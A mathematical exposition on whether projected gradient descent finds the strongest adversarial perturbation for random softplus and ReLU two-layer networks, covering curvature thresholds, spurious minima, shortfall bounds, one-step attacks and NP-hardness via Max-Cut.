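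This improves on the two theorems. The permitted radius is of order 1/log m instead of 1/(log m)², which for the image means about 0.06 instead of 0.004. The step size no longer has to be smaller than ε². PGD can start anywhere, including at zero, and it converges to the minimum itself instead of only getting close to it. The "high probability" is now only over the random weights.

A cruder bound on the curvature gives a threshold without unknown constants. Let W be the matrix whose rows are the weight vectors. Since σ″ is at most 1/4, the curvature at any input is at most ‖W‖²/(4√m), where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. For large Gaussian matrices with these variances, ‖W‖ is very unlikely to exceed (√m + √d)/√d by much. Combining this with a gradient length of 1/2 at the centre, Polyak's form of the small-ball condition becomes, up to small random corrections,

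ε < d√m/(√m + √d)².

For d = 784, the right-hand side is 7 for a network with 784 neurons, 4.8 with 10,000 and 0.19 with 17 million, the width where the original theorem begins to apply. Even at that width, the radius is about fifty times 0.004. The curvature bound holds at all inputs simultaneously, so each new image requires checking only the gradient.

### How much of the limit is real?

Both thresholds shrink as the network gets wider, but this is probably a feature of the proofs. The bound with ‖W‖ treats all neurons as if they bent the output in the same direction. In fact about half the aᵣ are positive and half are negative, so most of the bending cancels. At a fixed input with small wᵣ·x, each entry of ∇²f off the diagonal is a sum of m independent terms with mean zero, and its standard deviation is about 1/(4d). The largest eigenvalue of a symmetric random matrix with entries of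 this size is about

2√d · 1/(4d) = 1/(2√d).

For the image, this curvature is 0.018, and the gradient length is 0.5. If that held throughout the ball, the small-ball condition would allow ε up to √d/2 = 14 at any width well above d. An image with 784 pixel values between 0 and 1 has length at most 28, so a perturbation of length 14 would be very large.

This estimate is heuristic because it describes the curvature at a typical fixed input, and the neurons may cancel less well near some of the infinitely many inputs in the ball. But it suggests that the threshold of 0.004 could be too small by a factor of several thousand. It also suggests that width has little to do with why PGD succeeds on these networks. In high dimensions, independent weights make the output nearly affine over a large ball, whether the network has 784 neurons or millions.

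The size of the threshold matters because very small balls contain no perturbation that changes a typical prediction. A perturbation of length 0.004 changes the output by about 0.002. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) studies random networks whose output at a typical input has size about 1, and proves that one gradient step of length about 1 is enough to change the output's sign, while the input has length √d. For smooth activations, the result covers any width that grows more slowly than exponentially in d. The original theorem covers only balls with a radius about 250 times smaller than the perturbations that change a typical prediction, and it guarantees only that PGD comes close to a local minimum there. The bound with ‖W‖ does cover a radius of 1, for networks with up to about 500,000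 neurons when d = 784.

*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the one-step result to a broader class of activations. As d and m grow, there are step sizes for which the step becomes vanishingly short compared with the input but still changes the sign of the output with high probability. For Lipschitz activations, the paper also gives an explicit rate. Both results are what we would expect if the output is nearly affine at this scale, because an affine function changes fastest along its gradient. However, neither proves that the step finds the strongest perturbation in its ball.

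The small-ball condition has reappeared in work on training methods. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) writes the best perturbation as a fixed point of the map T from the small-ball proof. It states that repeating this map converges if K = 2ε · curvature/‖gradient at the input‖ is below 1, which is Polyak's condition. The paper derives K only by comparing points with the centre, which does not by itself show that the map brings every pair of points closer together. The small-ball theorem supplies this step if the curvature bound holds on the whole ball. For the output of a random softplus network with d = 784 and ε = 1, the heuristic curvature gives K of about 0.07.

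### When the ball reaches the label

At a radius of 1 or more, the assumption about |y − f| becomes the more restrictive one. An almost affine output with gradient length 1/2 can rise or fall by about ε/2 within the ball, so once ε exceeds roughly twice the initial error |y − f(x)|, some perturbation makes the prediction equal to y. F can then have a second local minimum, as in the earlier example with label 8.

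Thaker (2019), in *Understanding the Convergence of Adversarial Training for Overparameterized Linear Neural Networks*, studies two-layer networks with no activation function, whose output is exactly affine. He does not assume that the label lies outside the range of outputs over the ball. He proves that PGD started from the centre of the ball always reaches the strongest attack. For a random start at weight initialisation, his proof needs additional assumptions about the data.

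This is because PGD always increases the error by moving away from the hyperplane on which f = y. The strongest attack lies on the same side of this hyperplane as zero, the centre of the allowed perturbations, because there is more room to move away on that side. A run from zero therefore moves towards the strongest attack, while a run from a random point moves away from it if it starts on the other side.

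How often this happens depends on the scale of the weights. In high dimensions, the component of a random starting point along the gradient is roughly normal with standard deviation ε/√d. The distance from the centre to the hyperplane is |y − f(x)|/‖∇f‖. In Thaker's scaling, the gradient has length about √d, so PGD fails with the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds |y − f(x)|/ε, which is about 16% if the initial error equals ε. With Xavier weights, the gradient has length about 1/2, and the threshold becomes 2√d · |y − f(x)|/ε. For d = 784, an initial error of 1 and ε = 3, the threshold is almost 19 standard deviations, so although the spurious minimum exists, a random start almost never leads to it.

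So the assumption about |y − f| is needed for the claim that there is only one local minimum, but it matters much less for whether PGD succeeds on an untrained network. Deng and colleagues also extend their results to any loss whose derivative with respect to f has an absolute value between two positive constants on the ball and whose second derivative is bounded. Two-class cross-entropy meets both conditions automatically.

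### Experiments with the scale of the inputs

People often choose ε as a fixed fraction of the length of the input. Deng and colleagues call this fraction the perturbation ratio. Their theory predicts that it helps to shrink all the inputs while keeping the ratio the same, because ε then shrinks too and the gradient changes less across the ball.

They test this on a softplus network with 16 hidden neurons and two input coordinates, small enough to plot the whole loss landscape. They draw a random input with norm at most 0.01, 1 or 100, set ε to 0.1, 1 or 10 times that bound, and compute the loss at 10,000 random perturbations in the ball of radius ε. They start PGD at the local maximum they found among these samples and use the best of ten step sizes between 10⁻⁶ and 1,000.

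At scale 0.01, the landscape has a single local minimum even at ratio 10, where the perturbation can be ten times as long as the input scale, and PGD leaves the maximum within a few steps. At larger scales, the landscape can have many local minima and PGD takes longer to leave the maximum. At scale 100, the landscape is very complex at the largest ratio and looks regular only when the ratio is small. If we ignore the constants, the theorem's conditions are mild for d = 2. The width must be at least 5.7 and ε must be below 0.13. At scale 0.01, the largest ball has radius 0.1.

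The shape of softplus explains most of this pattern. Close to zero,

log(1 + e^z) ≈ log 2 + z/2 + z²/8,

so when every wᵣ·(x + δ) is small, the network is nearly affine. For large positive or negative z, softplus is almost the same as ReLU, and a large enough ball contains what look like sharp bends. These bends all pass through the origin of input space, because the neurons have no bias terms. At a large scale, a small ratio keeps the ball around a long input away from the origin and lets it avoid many of the bends. This is probably why the ratio matters so much there.

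Multiplying every input by 0.01 has the same effect on the output as multiplying every wᵣ by 0.01, since only their inner products enter the network. This scaling makes the search easier because the untrained network becomes almost an affine function of the original image. Training can undo this by making the weights larger, and Deng and colleagues find that leaving a maximum becomes harder after many epochs of adversarial training.

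They also compare networks with 16, 128 and 1,024 neurons, again in two dimensions and with ratio 10, and find that wider networks generally have more regular landscapes. As the width m grows, each neuron contributes less to the output, and the bends of individual neurons blend into a smoother function. Their theorem does not predict this trend, since its threshold 1/(log m)² shrinks as m grows. The comparison supports the view that the logarithms are an artifact of the proof.

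A second experiment uses MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and a multilayer convolutional network that classifies digits as odd or even. The theorem does not cover such a network. Deng and colleagues pick a random image, run 1,000 rounds of PGD to find a local maximum of F, and then run 1,000 more from there towards a minimum, all with step size 1. At input scale 0.1, PGD leaves the maximum easily even with ratio 10. At scale 10, it leaves more easily when the ratio is smaller. At scale 1,000, it has difficulty leaving even with ratio 0.001.

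This agrees with the prediction that small inputs help, but the radius of the ball cannot be the whole reason. PGD leaves the maximum easily at scale 0.1 with ratio 10 but not at scale 1,000 with ratio 0.001, although the radius is the same. Very large inputs may produce outputs where the loss is almost flat, and a step size of 1 may work better at some scales than at others. The curves show how quickly PGD leaves a bad starting point, but not whether it ends at the strongest attack in the ball.

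## Does the result hold for ReLU networks?

The guarantees for softplus networks rely on a bound on the activation's second derivative. The ReLU has no such bound, because its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Replacing it with the smooth approximation log(1 + e^(βz))/β does not solve the problem. This function approaches the ReLU as β grows, but its second derivative has a maximum of β/4, so the crude radius from the small-ball theorem shrinks to zero like 1/β.

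The claim that there is only one local minimum is false for ReLU networks, and a network with two neurons is enough to refute it. In high dimensions, even when PGD misses the global minimum, it probably stops at a local minimum that is almost as low. As before, the random networks below have Xavier weights and no biases. The input has length √d, so each wᵣ·x is roughly standard normal.

### Only the ratio of radius to input length matters

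The ReLU satisfies max(0, cz) = c·max(0, z) for every c > 0, and so does the leaky ReLU with its own formula. A network without biases inherits this property:

f(cx) = c f(x).

The ball of radius cε around cx is therefore a scaled copy of the ball of radius ε around x. The outputs of f are c times as large, and its local minima are at the same relative positions, so ε and ‖x‖ matter only through their ratio ε/‖x‖.

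This rules out a direct translation of the softplus theorem. If some theorem guaranteed a single minimum for every input whenever ε is below a fixed number such as 0.004, shrinking the inputs would extend it to balls of any size. It also removes the remedy of shrinking all the inputs, which worked for softplus, because a ReLU network looks the same at every magnification around the origin. (The label does not shrink with the inputs, so the squared loss can still change if y − f changes sign somewhere in the ball.)

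Scale invariance also helps the attacker. Differentiating f(cz) = c f(z) with respect to c at c = 1 gives f(z) = ∇f(z)·z, so the gradient can vanish only where the output is zero. If the output is positive on the whole ball, f has no stationary point inside it, so PGD can stop only on the sphere.

Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, study the strongest attack, which is the perturbation in the ball that minimises the output times the sign of the label. They prove that some optimal perturbation lies on the boundary of the ball if ‖x‖ ≥ ε or if the network has fewer neurons than input coordinates. Otherwise, some optimal perturbation is either on the boundary or equal to δ = −x, which makes the input zero.

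To see why, suppose an optimal point lies inside the ball. The output f is linear along the ray from the origin of input space through this point. If f is zero or negative at the point, the attacker can move outward to the sphere without increasing f. If f is positive, moving inward decreases it, and the attacker reaches the sphere before passing the origin as long as ‖x‖ ≥ ε. If the network has fewer neurons than input coordinates, the attacker can also reach the sphere by moving in a direction perpendicular to all the weight vectors, along which f is constant.

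When ‖x‖ ≥ ε, Awasthi and colleagues also give a formula for the best perturbation in terms of which neurons are on, off or exactly at their kink. Let P be the projection onto the span of the weight vectors of the neurons at their kink, and let g be the part of Σ aᵣwᵣ, summed over the active neurons, that is perpendicular to this span. Then

δ = −Px − √(ε² − ‖Px‖²) · g/‖g‖.

If no neuron is at its kink, this is the usual step of length ε against the gradient. Otherwise the attacker uses part of the budget to reach the kinks and the rest to move along them. The formula solves the problem only if we already know the right pattern of neurons, and the number of possible patterns can be enormous.

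Optima on kinks also change how PGD behaves. Consider f(z) = max(0, z₁) − ½|z₂|, which takes three ReLU neurons, at x = (2, −0.1) with label 0 and ε = 1. The output is positive on the whole ball, so the attacker wants to raise it. The best perturbation is (0.995, 0.1), which lands exactly on the kink z₂ = 0 and gives an output of 2.995. PGD with step size 0.05 keeps jumping across the kink instead of settling there, with outputs between about 2.93 and 2.995, because the gradient on each side points towards the other. Smaller steps make the jumps smaller.

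### The nearest kink

PGD is exact on any ball that no kink crosses, provided that the label lies outside the range of outputs. The kink of neuron r lies at distance |wᵣ·x|/‖wᵣ‖ from the input. In high dimensions ‖wᵣ‖ is close to 1, so these distances behave like the absolute values of m independent standard normal numbers. The smallest of them is on average about

√(π/2)/m ≈ 1.25/m.

For 10,000 neurons this is 0.000125. The radius within which PGD is exact is inversely proportional to the width, so it shrinks much faster than the softplus thresholds, which involve logarithms.

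Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, prove the same scaling for networks of any depth with random weights and biases. In these networks, the average distance from a random input to the nearest kink is at least a constant divided by the number of neurons. They also measured this distance in fully connected networks for MNIST, at 10,000 sample points per network. It stayed between about 0.4 and 1.5 divided by the number of neurons before and during training. The distance grew quickly early in training and then shrank, but only by small factors.

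Hanin and Rolnick suggest the distance to the nearest kink as a heuristic lower bound on the distance to an adversarial example, since two inputs with no kink between them are unlikely to get different labels. The bound is very loose. In a random two-layer network with 10,000 neurons, the perturbation that changes the sign of the output is typically more than 5,000 times as long as the distance to the nearest kink. A ball of radius 1 meets about 68% of the kinks, which is the probability that a standard normal variable lies between −1 and 1. A useful result for ReLU networks therefore has to hold on balls that contain many kinks.

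### A spurious minimum with two neurons

Take the network

f(z) = max(0, z₁) + ½ max(0, z₂)

at x = (2, −0.1), with label 0 and ε = 1. The output is at least 1 everywhere in the ball, so the adversarial objective is F = −f², and the attacker wants to make f as large as possible. At the input only the first neuron is on. The second switches on once δ₂ exceeds 0.1.

From zero, PGD sees the gradient (1, 0) and moves straight to the right until it reaches (1, 0), where f = 3. The second neuron is still off, the gradient points straight outward and PGD stops. But if both neurons are on, the gradient is (1, ½), and the best point in that direction is (0.894, 0.447), where

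f = 1.95 + √1.25 ≈ 3.068.

This is the global maximum of f, so (1, 0) is a spurious local minimum of F. On the circle between the two points, f falls only to 2.995, but this dip of 0.005 is enough to make PGD miss the better attack.

PGD never crosses the kink at δ₂ = 0.1, whatever the step size. Below the kink, every gradient step is horizontal, and the projection can only bring δ₂ closer to zero. Above it, every step turns the perturbation towards (0.894, 0.447). The part of the disc above the kink has 44% of the area, so a uniformly random start finds the strongest attack 44% of the time. With ten independent random starts, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.56¹⁰, or about 99.7%.

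Starting from zero is the bad choice here, whereas in the earlier quadratic example and in Thaker's linear networks it was the safe one.

A leaky ReLU removes the spurious minimum once its slope α on the negative side exceeds about 0.2. The gradient below the kink is (1, α/2), and its upward component moves PGD towards the kink. At these slopes, PGD crosses the kink from every starting point below it.

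In this network, PGD stops at the wrong point, but its attack is almost as strong as possible. Starting from zero, PGD raises the output by 1, which is 94% of the 1.068 increase from the strongest attack. The loss is 9 under PGD's attack and 9.41 under the strongest attack.

### How many spurious minima does a wide network have?

With two input coordinates, a heuristic argument suggests that the number of local optima grows with the width. As we move once around the perturbation circle, the slope of f along the circle jumps at every kink by an amount of order 1/√m, upward if aᵣ is positive and downward if it is negative. These signs are independent coin flips, so the jumps add up to a random walk. The slope also changes smoothly because the direction of the path turns. f has a local optimum on the circle wherever the slope changes sign.

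A smooth slope would change sign once and move on. A random walk that starts near zero changes sign about √N times in N steps, up to a constant factor. To see how long the walk matters, consider a stretch of the circle with angle Δ. The turning of the path changes the slope by an amount of order Δ. The path also crosses about m(ε/‖x‖)Δ kinks, and their random jumps add up to about √((ε/‖x‖)Δ). The smooth part takes over when Δ is about ε/‖x‖. By then the path has crossed about m(ε/‖x‖)² kinks, so the slope has changed sign about

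(ε/‖x‖)√m

times. This derivation ignores constant factors and is not a proof, but it suggests that a wider network has more local optima, each of them shallower. That fits the plots by Deng and colleagues, in which wider networks look more regular. Ripples this small would be invisible in a plot of the loss.

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) prove the random-walk picture for one-dimensional inputs. Their network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, with random biases that spread the kinks along the input line. As the input moves, the derivative of the output changes by one random weight at each kink. As the width grows, and after the line is rescaled, this derivative converges to Brownian motion, the continuous limit of a random walk. Brownian motion crosses zero infinitely often near each of its zeros. The title refers to a different effect in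 deep networks, where gradients at nearby inputs become almost unrelated, like white noise.

*Critical Points of Random Neural Networks* (Di Lillo, 2025) studies networks on the unit sphere of inputs, in the limit of infinite width. For sufficiently smooth activations, Di Lillo derives formulas for the expected number of critical points, which is finite. His method requires a smoothness index above 2, but the ReLU's index is 3/2. He therefore counted the ReLU's critical points numerically on grids, and the count kept rising as the grid became finer. He conjectures that there may be infinitely many but leaves a rigorous analysis to future work.

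Neither result gives the number of local minima on a perturbation sphere for a finite network with hundreds of inputs. The planar argument does not extend to high dimensions, because a local minimum there must be a minimum in every direction along the sphere at once, and each kink bends f in only one direction. It is an open question whether a wide random ReLU network with 784 inputs usually has one local minimum in the ball or a huge number of them.

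### How much can a spurious minimum cost?

An attacker can live with many minima if they are all about equally low. Suppose that the attack lowers f, and write f(δ) for the output at x + δ. Let ω be the largest difference ‖∇f(u) − ∇f(v)‖ between the gradients at any two perturbations in the ball. Then every stationary point δ satisfies

f(δ) ≤ min f + 2εω.

The proof takes two lines. If δ* is the global minimum, the change from f(δ) to f(δ*) is the average gradient along the segment between them, multiplied by δ* − δ, and therefore

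f(δ*) − f(δ) ≥ ∇f(δ)·(δ* − δ) − ω‖δ* − δ‖.

The first term on the right is not negative, because at a stationary point −∇f is zero or points straight out of the ball, and no other point of the ball lies further in that direction. The shortfall is therefore at most ω‖δ* − δ‖, which is at most 2εω because two points in the ball are at most 2ε apart. Kinks in f don't invalidate this bound, because f is continuous and the average gradient still gives its change.

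In the two-neuron example, with signs reversed, the gradients (1, 0) and (1, ½) differ by ω = 0.5 and the two optima are 0.46 apart, so the shortfall is at most 0.23. The actual shortfall is 0.068.

A single gradient step has a similar guarantee. Let ω₀ be the largest difference between the gradient at the centre and the gradient at any other point in the ball. A step of length ε against the gradient at the centre lowers f by at least ε(‖∇f(0)‖ − ω₀), and no perturbation in the ball can lower it by more than ε(‖∇f(0)‖ + ω₀). So the strongest attack lowers f by at most 2εω₀ more than this step does.

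#### One perturbation at a time

For a random network and a perturbation chosen without looking at the weights, the change in the gradient is easy to estimate. Suppose that the perturbation turns the input by an angle θ. Each kink is a random hyperplane through the origin, so it lies between the two inputs with probability θ/π. The neurons that switch add independent vectors to the gradient, each of length about 1/√m, and the squared length of their sum is about θ/π. The squared length of the gradient itself is about 1/2, because half the neurons are on. The relative change is therefore about

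√(2θ/π).

Turning the input by θ = 0.01 radian changes the gradient by 8%. An image with d = 784 has length 28 here, so a perpendicular perturbation of length 1 turns it by 0.036 radian and changes the gradient by about 15%. With 10,000 neurons, the straight path to the perturbed image crosses about 114 kinks, or 1.1% of the total, although 68% of the kinks pass through the ball. The change in the gradient does not depend on the width, because more neurons switch in a wider network but each contributes less.

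For a leaky ReLU, the jump at each kink is multiplied by 1 − α, and the relative change becomes (1 − α)√(2θ/(π(1 + α²))). With α = 0.5, the relative change drops from 15% to about 7%.

The square root explains why the small-ball theorem fails at short distances. That theorem needs the map T(δ) = −ε∇f(δ)/‖∇f(δ)‖ to bring any two points closer together. If two perturbations are a distance s apart, the angle between the two inputs is at most about s/‖x‖, and T moves them to points about

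ε√(2s/(π‖x‖))

apart. This is less than s when s is above 2ε²/(π‖x‖), and more than s below it. T still pulls distant points together but can push very close ones apart. Since two stationary points stay where they are under T, they can be at most about 2ε²/(π‖x‖) apart.

For the image with ε = 1, this distance is 0.023. Two gradients that far apart differ by about 0.016, so the shortfall is at most about 0.0004, while the attack changes the output by about 0.7. If this estimate is right, the output of a random ReLU network has a single broad basin with very shallow local minima near the bottom, and a PGD run that stops at the wrong minimum loses less than 0.1% of the possible change.

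The estimate is weak because its formula describes a pair of perturbations fixed in advance, while stationary points depend on the weights. Among the infinitely many pairs in the ball, some will have gradients that differ by more than the formula predicts. A proof needs a bound that holds for all perturbations at once.

#### The whole ball at once

Bubeck and colleagues prove such a bound as a step towards their attack theorem for ReLU networks. For a radius ε between 1 and √d/2, with high probability over the weights,

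ω₀ ≤ 20 (ε log²(εm) √(log d / d))^(1/4) + 40 √(d/m) log(εm).

The first term comes from a fine grid of perturbations. At each grid point, the change in the gradient is small with very high probability, so it is small at all of them at once. The second term covers the perturbations between grid points. A smooth network's gradient hardly changes over such tiny distances, but a ReLU network's gradient can jump. Bubeck and colleagues show that at most 4d neurons switch on or off within the small neighbourhood of a grid point, and that no group of 4d neurons contributes more than about √(d/m) to the gradient, up to logarithmic factors. Their theorem therefore requires a width m well above d.

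Together, the bound and the two-line proof give a guarantee for PGD that Bubeck and colleagues do not state. Any two gradients in the ball differ by at most 2ω₀, so every stationary point is within 4εω₀ of the global minimum. The gradient at the input has length about 0.7. If the radius stays fixed and m = d², for example, both terms of the bound go to zero as d grows. When d is large, every point where PGD can stop therefore achieves almost all of the possible change in the output, wherever it starts and whether or not the ball contains spurious minima.

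The constants make this guarantee useless at realistic sizes. For d = 784, m = 10,000 and ε = 1, the bound on ω₀ is about 137, roughly 200 times the length of the gradient. Even at the most favourable width, d would have to exceed 10²⁰ for the bound to fall below that length. The bound is loose partly because the proof has a fourth root where the calculation for a single perturbation gives a square root. But no argument here turns the estimate of 0.0004 into a theorem that applies to a real image.

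### Gradient steps that flip the label

Several theorems show that gradient methods find adversarial examples for random ReLU networks. However, these methods only need to find a perturbation that changes the sign of the output, which need not be the global minimum of F.

Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, study narrow networks, whose width grows with the input dimension d while the ratio of width to d goes to zero. They use gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. With high probability, following the flow along a path of length about ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors, flips the sign of the network's output.

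The proof bounds the gradient's length from below throughout a ball around the input. Moving the input by about √(log d) switches off at most O(log d) of the neurons that were clearly on, so a fixed share of all neurons stays on. In a network much narrower than d, the weight vectors are close to perpendicular, so no combination of that many of them can nearly cancel. The gradient therefore keeps at least a constant length, and the output falls steadily until it changes sign. This also means that PGD has no stationary point inside the ball, but the proof does not show which point on the sphere PGD reaches.

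Daniely and Schacham conjectured that the restriction to narrow networks is unnecessary. Bubeck and colleagues confirmed this for widths from about d log² d up to e^(d^0.24), where a single gradient step is enough, but left widths around d unresolved. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) covers those widths and extends the result to any constant number of layers. None of the three papers covers networks whose width is exponential in d. Bubeck and colleagues expect such networks to behave like the infinite-width limit, which would need different methods.

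Bartlett and colleagues use the same principle as the bound on the shortfall. For any step u, the error of the linear prediction f(x) + u·∇f(x) is at most ‖u‖ times the largest change in the gradient within distance ‖u‖ of the input. The gradient may jump at every kink, as long as its total change stays well below the gradient's length. Their conditions are also asymptotic. For a two-layer network, the proof assumes that both the width and the input dimension are at least (C log D)²⁴⁰, where D is the larger of the two. With C = 1 and D = 22,000, this minimum is about 10²⁴⁰.

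For an input of length √d, the results compare as follows.

| Result | Activation | Width | Length of the perturbation | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | ReLU | Growing, but a vanishing fraction of d | Order 1, up to logarithms | Gradient flow |
| Bubeck and colleagues | ReLU | From about d log² d to e^(d^0.24) | Order 1 | One step |
| Bartlett and colleagues | ReLU, constant depth | From a power of log d to subexponential in d | Order 1 | One step |
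| *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* | General | Growing with d | Vanishing relative to √d | One step |

Bubeck and colleagues also tested the one-step attack on random networks of moderate size. They drew 10,000 samples for each combination of width and dimension and searched for the shortest gradient step that changes the sign of the output. With one hidden layer, and width and dimension both above 50, they found such a step every time. The required multiple of the gradient hardly depended on the width or the dimension. The constants in the theorems are therefore far too pessimistic for flipping the label, and they may be equally pessimistic for finding the global minimum, which the experiment did not measure.

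Bubeck and colleagues note that a step along Σ aᵣwᵣ also flips the sign of a ReLU network's output. This direction is the same for every input, so the attacker doesn't need the gradient at the input. The step works because max(0, z) = z/2 + |z|/2, and the z/2 terms add up to a linear function with constant gradient ½ Σ aᵣwᵣ. This vector has length about 0.5, compared with 0.7 for the full gradient, so a step along it changes the output by about 71% as much as a gradient step of the same length.

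As with smooth activations, the step need not be the strongest attack in its ball. For example, it can flip the label at length 0.7 in a ball of radius 5. A flip is still enough for an attacker who only wants a wrong label, and it proves that the network is not robust at this input.

Finding the global minimum matters when PGD fails to flip a label that a stronger attack would flip. Because the network is nearly linear, we can estimate how often this happens. At a random input, f(x) has standard deviation about 0.7, the same as the length of the gradient, so the distance to the nearest flip behaves like the absolute value of a standard normal number. Its median is 0.67, and a ball of radius 1 contains a flip about 68% of the time. If PGD achieves 2% less than the strongest attack, it misses a flip only when the nearest one is between about 0.98 and 1 away, which happens for about 1% of inputs.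 With the estimated shortfall of less than 0.1%, PGD would miss a flip for fewer than one input in a thousand.

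## What can be guaranteed for weights of any kind?

The estimates for random ReLU networks rely on the effects of most kinks cancelling out, which may not happen after training. For some weights, PGD stops far from the strongest attack, and no efficient algorithm can find that attack for every network unless P = NP, which almost all computer scientists doubt. Guarantees that hold for all weights are possible only in special cases or with a large error tolerance.

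### Max-Cut inside a network

Take a ReLU network whose neurons come in pairs with weight vectors wᵢ and −wᵢ, give every neuron the output weight 1, and let the input be x = 0. Since max(0, z) + max(0, −z) = |z|, the output is

f(δ) = Σᵢ |wᵢ·δ|.

Suppose the label is negative, so the attacker wants to raise f. Each absolute value is the larger of wᵢ·δ and −wᵢ·δ, so f(δ) is the largest value of (Σ sᵢwᵢ)·δ over all choices of signs sᵢ = ±1. On the unit ball, a linear function is largest in the direction of its coefficient vector, where it equals that vector's length. The maximum of f is therefore the largest value of ‖Σ sᵢwᵢ‖ over all choices of signs.

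With n pairs there are 2ⁿ choices, and finding the best one can be as hard as the Max-Cut problem. In Max-Cut, the task is to divide the vertices of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. To turn a graph into a network, use one input coordinate for each edge and one pair of neurons for each vertex. Give every edge an arbitrary direction, and let wᵢ have the entry 1 for each edge that leaves vertex i, −1 for each edge that enters it and 0 for all others. Then wᵢ·wⱼ is −1 if i and j are neighbours, and wᵢ·wᵢ is the number of edges at i. This table of inner products is called the Laplacian of the graph, and it gives

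‖Σ sᵢwᵢ‖² = Σ over edges (i, j) of (sᵢ − sⱼ)² = 4 · (number of edges between the groups).

The strongest attack therefore has value 2√c, where c is the size of the largest cut. Max-Cut is NP-hard, so finding the global minimum of F for arbitrary weights is NP-hard too.

The problem at x = 0, where the ratio ε/‖x‖ is infinite, also arises at any finite ratio. We can add an input coordinate that every weight vector ignores and make x as long as we like in that direction, and the ball around x still contains the same problem.

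### How PGD fails on a square

The smallest interesting graph is a square, with four vertices and four edges. Its network computes

f = |δ₁ − δ₄| + |δ₂ − δ₁| + |δ₃ − δ₂| + |δ₄ − δ₃|.

The largest cut puts opposite corners of the square together and cuts all four edges, so the maximum of f on the unit ball is 4, reached at (1, −1, 1, −1)/2 and its negative. Putting neighbouring corners together cuts only two edges, and this cut corresponds to the point (0, 1, 0, −1)/√2, where f is 2√2, or about 2.83. None of the four differences is zero there, so f is affine nearby, with gradient (0, 2, 0, −2). The gradient points straight out of the ball, so the point is a strict local maximum of f on the ball and a spurious local minimum of F, and PGD stops there.

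For every graph, PGD stays on the side of each kink where it starts. If sᵢ is the current sign of wᵢ·δ, the gradient is g = Σ sᵢwᵢ, and sᵢwᵢ·g is twice the number of cut edges at vertex i. Because this is never negative, a step along g cannot change any sign, and neither can the projection, which only rescales δ. The starting point therefore determines the cut, and PGD converges to the value 2√(edges cut) for any step size.

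For the square, the outcome depends only on the order of the four starting coordinates. A uniformly random start makes all 24 orders equally likely. In eight of them, δ₁ and δ₃ are either both larger or both smaller than δ₂ and δ₄, and PGD reaches the maximum. In the other 16, it ends with f at 2.83, 71% of the maximum. In eight of these 16, the end point lies on a kink and is not a local maximum, because crossing the kink would raise f. Starting from zero does not help, because f has its minimum there and every neuron is exactly at its kink.

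Each start has a one-in-three chance of solving the square, so a few restarts are enough, but they don't solve larger graphs such as the ten-dimensional cube, whose vertices and edges give a network with 2,048 neurons and 5,120 inputs. The cube's largest cut separates vertices with an even number of ones in their coordinates from those with an odd number, and it cuts every edge. The weight vectors of the 512 even vertices are perpendicular to each other, so a random start gives them independent signs. PGD reaches the maximum only if all these signs agree, which has probability 2⁻⁵¹¹, or less than 10⁻¹⁵³.

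A typical run still finds a fairly strong attack. The probability that a random start cuts a given edge is the angle between the two weight vectors divided by π, here about 53%, and a cut containing that fraction of the edges gives 73% of the maximum. But some stopping points are much worse. Splitting the cube into two halves along one coordinate cuts only one edge at each vertex, which is enough to make the split a strict local maximum. Its value is 1/√10, or 32%, of the global maximum. In a k-dimensional cube the fraction is 1/√k, so no fixed fraction can be guaranteed for all weights. In the random networks of the previous section, the estimated loss was below 0.1%.

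### Published hardness results

In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues made the best-known claim that exact search is hard. They argued that verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks, where verification means deciding whether any input in an allowed region leads to an output in a forbidden region. Their proof translates logical formulas into networks. For example, 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) computes "or" because it is 1 if at least one of the three inputs is 1, and 0 if all are 0. A formula built from such clauses has a solution exactly when some input makes every clause output 1.

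Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found flaws in both halves of this proof and repaired them. One flaw concerns the inputs, which must be close to 0 or 1 for the translation to work. Katz and colleagues try to enforce this with a small extra network that computes max(0, t − q) + max(0, q − 1 + t) for each input q, where t is tiny, and they require the output to lie between 0 and t. But this allows q = 0.5, which gives the output 0. Requiring the output to equal t exactly would leave only q = 0 and q = 1. Sälzer and Lange also show that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and a single output, so the difficulty doesn't come from depth.

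NP-hardness alone does not rule out a fast search when the input has few coordinates. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for two-layer networks, deciding whether f is positive anywhere is W[1]-hard in the input dimension d. Under standard assumptions, this excludes any algorithm whose running time is some function of d times a polynomial of fixed degree in the network's size. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption about how long it takes to solve logical formulas, the degree must grow in proportion to d.

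The proof starts with a graph whose vertices have k colours. The problem is to find a clique, a set of vertices that are all joined to each other, with one vertex of each colour. Each vertex gets a whole number, chosen so that no two pairs of numbers have the same sum. The network has only k inputs, one for each colour. Its hidden neurons produce a narrow peak of height 1 wherever an input equals the number of a vertex of its colour, and another wherever the sum of two inputs equals the sum of the numbers of two joined vertices. If the graph has the required clique, setting each input to the number of the clique's vertex of that colour gives peaks that add up to k + k(k − 1)/2. Otherwise the maximum is lower by at least 1.

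Subtracting a suitable constant turns this into a function that is positive somewhere only if the clique exists. Froese and colleagues conclude that approximating a two-layer network's maximum over a region with flat sides is hard within any factor. The same is true for the Euclidean ball, because their positivity result also covers networks without biases. In such a network, scaling an input towards zero keeps a positive output positive, so if any input has a positive output, some input in the perturbation ball around x = 0 does too. An attack algorithm that always achieved even a thousandth of the maximum would therefore determine whether f is positive anywhere.

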